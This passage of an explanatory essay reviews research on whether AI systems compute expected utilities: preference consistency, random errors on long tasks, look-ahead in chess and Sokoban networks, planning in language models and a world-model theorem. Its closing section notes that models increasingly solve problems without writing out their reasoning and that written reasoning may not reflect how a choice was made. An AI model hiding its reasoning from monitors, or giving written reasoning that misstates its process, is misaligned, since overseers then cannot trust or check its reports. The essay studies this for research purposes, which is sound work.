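Another result from the same study suggests that models don't become coherent in every way as they become more capable. Models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum after a delay of up to five years. A hyperbolic discount curve fit these choices better in more capable models. One such curve values a sum at its amount divided by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. An agent with this curve would take $1,000 now over $1,080 in a month, which is worth about $982 to it. But it would choose $1,080 in 13 months over $1,000 in 12.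 A year later it would want to switch to the $1,000, and might pay to do so.

The main objection is that averaging can hide how much a single answer depends on wording or position. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time once the researchers have swapped the order, so it looks indifferent, and indifference is compatible with a utility function. This matters because people who use a model get its individual answers, not the average. Mazeika and colleagues did find that more capable models answered more decisively and more consistently across framings, so the problem may shrink with capability. But the two 2026 studies mentioned earlier, of language models' economic preferences and of their forecasts, still found answers that depended on how a question was phrased.

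The study also can't detect the kind of inconsistency that complexity theory predicts, because comparing two short descriptions takes little computation. Camara's greedy agent, whose choices from pairs conflict only with its choices from larger menus, would pass a test made up of pairs. The results therefore support the claim that capable models have fairly consistent preferences over pairs of outcomes, but they provide little evidence about what the models do when acting on those preferences is hard.

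### Random errors on long tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did vary how hard the tasks were. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. For each task, they ran the same model at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much the results scatter. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of the total error.

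Suppose a model writes a program to pass a test, and the program passes in 70 percent of runs. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the model's average squared distance from a perfect score is 0.3. Its average score is 0.3 below perfect, so bias² is 0.09. The other 0.21 is variance, and the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3, or 70 percent. A model that failed every time would have an error-incoherence of zero.

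The example also shows that a high error-incoherence score doesn't necessarily mean a model is unreliable. The score reflects the kind of errors a model makes, not how many. With a single pass-or-fail test, it always equals the success rate, so a model that passes 95 percent of the time scores 95 percent, though most people would call it reliable.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were more random on questions they reasoned about for longer. Those questions also tend to be harder, so for the science questions and programming tasks the researchers compared runs of the same model on the same task. Errors were more random in runs with more reasoning or more actions than usual. These runs succeeded about as often as the others, so differences in success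 rates can't account for the result.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. With size, the remaining errors became more systematic on easy general-knowledge questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a method that walks step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended closer to that point, and the systematic part of their error shrank much faster than the random part. Hägele and colleagues read this as a sign that networks learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

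They conclude that future AI failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, they add that if developers train a system toward a badly specified goal, the systematic part of its errors could come to dominate as the system improves. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they did not test this case.

The study compares models with a given standard and doesn't test whether another utility function would fit their behavior. Random errors don't always violate the axioms, since a maximizer may pick either of two answers it considers equally likely to be right. This explanation is less convincing here, because on the multiple-choice questions the researchers asked the leading models for the probability that each option was correct, and an uncertain model could have given the same probabilities every time.

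The results don't contradict *Utility Engineering* either. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more consistent on simple comparisons, and Hägele and colleagues found the same on easy questions. The two studies would conflict only if stated preferences also stayed consistent on long and difficult tasks, which Mazeika and colleagues didn't examine. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since surpassed them.

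*The Hot Mess of AI* also studies a different kind of difficulty from the one hardness theorems describe. Its science questions may be hard because the model lacks a fact, and its task of finding the lowest point of a bowl is tractable. Some of the randomness is also easy to remove. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten left about a tenth of it, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging only works when a model can answer again from the beginning, so an agent can't use it on actions it has already taken, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file.

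## What AI systems compute when they choose

Even a consistent record of choices doesn't show how a system made them. The agent that calculated square roots and the agent with the lookup table made the same choice from every menu in the table. To find out whether an AI system calculates expected utilities, researchers have to know how its designers built it or examine its internal workings.

### A planner, a value learner and a policy

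Designers have three basic ways to make a system choose. A planner uses a model to predict what each action leads to and evaluates those outcomes before acting. A value learner stores an estimate of how good each action is in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. A policy maps situations directly to actions and needs no value estimates.

Suppose a robot can go through a left or a right door and then open one of the two boxes behind it. Behind the left door, box A has an 80 percent chance of holding $10 and is otherwise empty, and box B holds $2. Behind the right door, box C holds $6 and box D holds $5. The robot's utility is the number of dollars it gets.

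A planner calculates that A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the left door is worth 8 and the right door 6. After long practice here, a value learner stores about 8 for the left door, 6 for the right door and one number for each box, but not the 80 percent or the $10. A policy stores only three instructions: go left, open A in the room with A and B, and open C in the room with C and D.

All three robots go left and open box A. They can behave differently if box A holds only $1 from now on, or if someone swaps the rooms behind the doors. The table shows what each robot does immediately after each change and how much it gets on average.

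| Robot | Before any change | Box A holds $1 | Rooms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | left, A: $8 | right, C: $6 | right, A: $8 |
| Value learner | left, A: $8 | left, B: $2 | left, C: $6 |
| Policy | left, A: $8 | left, A: $1 | left, C: $6 |

The planner adapts immediately if it knows about the change. Suppose the value learner has opened A once and corrected its number for that box to 1. Its number for the left door is still 8, so it goes left, opens B because that is now the better box, and gets $2. Under a common learning rule, it then moves its number for the door partway toward the value of what it found there. If it moves halfway, the number drops from 8 to 5, and next time the robot goes right. The policy has no number to correct, so it keeps opening A until further training changes it.

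Only the planner calculates an expected utility from probabilities and utilities. The value learner compares estimates of expected utility but has no record of what went into them, and the policy neither calculates nor compares expected utilities. A well-chosen change can reveal the difference only if training didn't already cover it. A policy that receives the contents of the boxes as input, and was trained on thousands of different contents, might switch doors as reliably as the planner.

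Planning takes a lot of computation when it involves looking many steps ahead. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means considering some 730 million sequences. Value learners and policies avoid this search because the computation is done during training, but they need an output for every situation they might encounter. Designers therefore use neural networks, which can generalize to situations that never came up in training.

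### Chess without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million online chess games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches through future moves, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to reproduce these 15 billion estimates. To choose a move, a network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, without searching through the opponent's replies.

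The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, while its teacher solved 99.8 percent. Memorization can't explain the network's performance, because almost every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data.

If winning has a utility of 1 and any other result has a utility of 0, the chance of winning equals the expected utility. This network therefore chooses by comparing estimates of expected utility, as a value learner does, regardless of how it arrives at each estimate.

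Ruoss and colleagues also compared three ways of using the networks in AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that learned by playing against themselves. Each program can suggest a move directly, rate the position after each legal move and pick the best, or combine both abilities in a search with 400 simulations. These are their ratings in a tournament among programs, which aren't comparable to ratings against humans:

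| Program | Suggested move | Best-rated position | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela's search has a 440-point Elo lead over its position ratings, which corresponds to scoring about 93 percent in a match. So on a problem as large as chess, the three methods choose differently even when they come from the same training.

### Looking ahead inside a network

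A network that doesn't search explicitly might still do something like searching within its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in the network that suggests moves for Leela. It has 15 layers, and for each of the 64 squares it keeps separate activations, which are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one puzzle, the player sacrifices a knight, the opponent captures it, and the player's rook gives checkmate.

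Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for a single square with those from a slightly different position and let the network finish its computation. They found an unusually large effect at the square where the player would move a piece after the opponent's reply, such as the rook's square in the example. At one middle layer, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. The most influential of 61 less relevant squares typically had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50 to about 37 percent.

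Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small program that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. It identified the player's next move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters. This is good evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them. But they studied only one line of play at a time, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a planner must.

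Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, even when the disruption affected only a later move. One would expect this if the network weighs the two lines against each other. Cruz also found weak traces of the player's fourth move, but couldn't rule out that all these results come from sophisticated pattern matching.

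A network may find the best move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would suggest if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the final layers replaced it. Many of these puzzles end in checkmate, and the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was working normally in them.

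The final layers seem to favor safe moves, but 87 percent of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had previously gotten wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed and to miss 129 that it had previously solved.

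In 97 percent of cases, Leela gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move it had suggested. The part of Leela that suggests moves therefore doesn't reliably pick the option that another part rates highest. An observer who found the look-ahead and assumed that it determined the move would have predicted the wrong move every time in these puzzles.

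### Plans in a box-pushing game

Researchers have described planning in more detail for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push may make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is NP-hard when boards can be of any size.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. They say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. For each square on the board, they used probes to read from the network whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these directions formed routes from boxes to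 targets, which the network revised as it kept computing. In one level, it replaced a short route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one. When the researchers changed the routes inside the network, its moves changed too.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found where it keeps these routes and how it builds them. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will later move from there in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. By editing the channels for box movements, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the network take a different action of their choosing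 in 86 percent of cases.

The network extends its routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route hits a wall, a negative number spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. If two routes conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues also used these findings to improve the network. It had been trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

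The Sokoban network's planning is much better understood than planning in chess, but the network doesn't calculate expected utility. Nothing in Sokoban is random, so it has no probabilities to weigh. It looks for a route that works, and when routes conflict, it chooses between them using numbers that measure how strongly it represents each one. Nobody has shown that these numbers measure how good the results would be.

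### Words that haven't been written yet

Language models produce text one piece at a time, so researchers have asked whether the models prepare later words in advance. According to *ParaScopes*, some of the strongest evidence that they do comes from studies that trace a model's internal steps, including the 2025 result "Planning in Poems".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families plan ahead when writing rhyming couplets. In all three families, probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and they did so better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break, the rhyme changed only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line and did not use the rhyme information at the line break.

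*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examines shorter plans. To choose between "a" and "an," for example, a model needs some information about the next word. Larger models had internal features that represented that word, and switching off these features made the models worse at choosing the right article. Such features were seldom active in smaller models.

These experiments show that some models settle on a later word before they write an earlier one. A person can do that by habit, as when starting a familiar proverb. To count as maximizing expected utility, a model would also have to consider several possible endings and rate how good each would be.

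### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that every sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model. "World model" has several meanings, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. In the theorem, it means a set of estimated probabilities, one for each way that an action could change the state of the environment.

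The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that the probabilities never change, and that every state can lead to every other. It also assumes that the agent always acts the same way given the same goal and history. For every goal with up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then the hall, then the garden", the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as a perfect agent would.

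Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate every probability P in the environment. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a lock opens with an unknown probability each time an agent tries it. With its first move, the agent must bet on whether the lock will open more than k times in 100 tries or at most k times, and it succeeds if the bet is right. A capable agent picks the more likely outcome. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 30, the lock opens about 30 percent of the time.

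For an event with a probability of one half and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, and at most 0.024 with 1,001 steps. For an event with a probability of 1 percent, the bound at 101 steps is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore be quite capable without knowing much about rare events. Richens and colleagues separately prove that an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action need not have a world model.

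Real agents may fail completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues trained such agents in a random environment with 20 states and could still recover the environment's probabilities fairly accurately, and more accurately when the agents could handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random, and to less general agents.

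### Why a world model is not a calculation

The theorem shows that someone could work out the probabilities from a capable agent's choices, but it doesn't imply that the agent calculates those probabilities or expected utilities. Similarly, someone could read the 10,000 rows of the lookup table and discover that they fit a square-root utility function, although the table contains no square roots. Richens and colleagues state that they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

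A world model also contains no utilities; in the theorem, the goals are supplied separately. Two robots could both know exactly what is behind each door and still prefer different boxes. Even an agent that knows all the probabilities and utilities still has to find the best option, which was the hard part for the agents in Camara's model.

Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from choices, but it requires the agent to satisfy his axioms, and the probabilities it yields may have nothing to do with the real world. The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires the agent to achieve its goals nearly as often as possible, but it could apply to an agent that violates Savage's axioms.

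### How far present methods can settle the matter

The design of some systems shows what they compute when they choose. The complete Leela program simulates many continuations, rates the positions they lead to and uses the ratings to decide which moves to explore further. It then plays the move it has explored most. This is an approximate calculation of expected utility, where utility depends on the result of the game.

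To test whether a trained system calculates expected utilities, researchers would need to find the parts of the calculation and change them one at a time. Suppose they found the robot's estimate of the chance that box A holds $10. Lowering it from 80 to 70 percent shouldn't change the robot's choice, because A would still be worth 7 and C is worth 6. Lowering it to 50 percent should send the robot to the right door, because A would then be worth only 5. The switch should come at 60 percent, and changing the size of the prize should move that threshold by a predictable amount. The studies of chess, Sokoban and language models changed moves, routes, words and a preference for safety, but none tested for this trade-off between probability and utility.

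Researchers can also find structure that isn't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named this problem after an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotions in a dead salmon. They report that many popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. Jenner and colleagues did some of this testing when they tried their probe on a copy of Leela with random parameters.

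Some leading interpretability teams no longer make a complete explanation of neural networks their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team historically focused on fully understanding the networks' mechanisms but now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons, which include the need to investigate unwanted behavior and to monitor reasoning that models don't write down, concern current safety needs rather than whether a complete explanation is possible. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Other researchers still pursue detailed explanations. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions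 of parameters. Even if that is right, knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't establish how the neurons jointly produce a choice.

Language models also write down their reasoning. A model may write that 0.8 × 10 is 8 and therefore choose the left door, but it may have settled on the door in some other way. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the text may become a less complete record of what models compute. To test whether the written calculation affected the choice, a researcher can change the 0.8 to 0.5 and let the model continue. If it still chooses the left door, the calculation probably didn't determine its choice.
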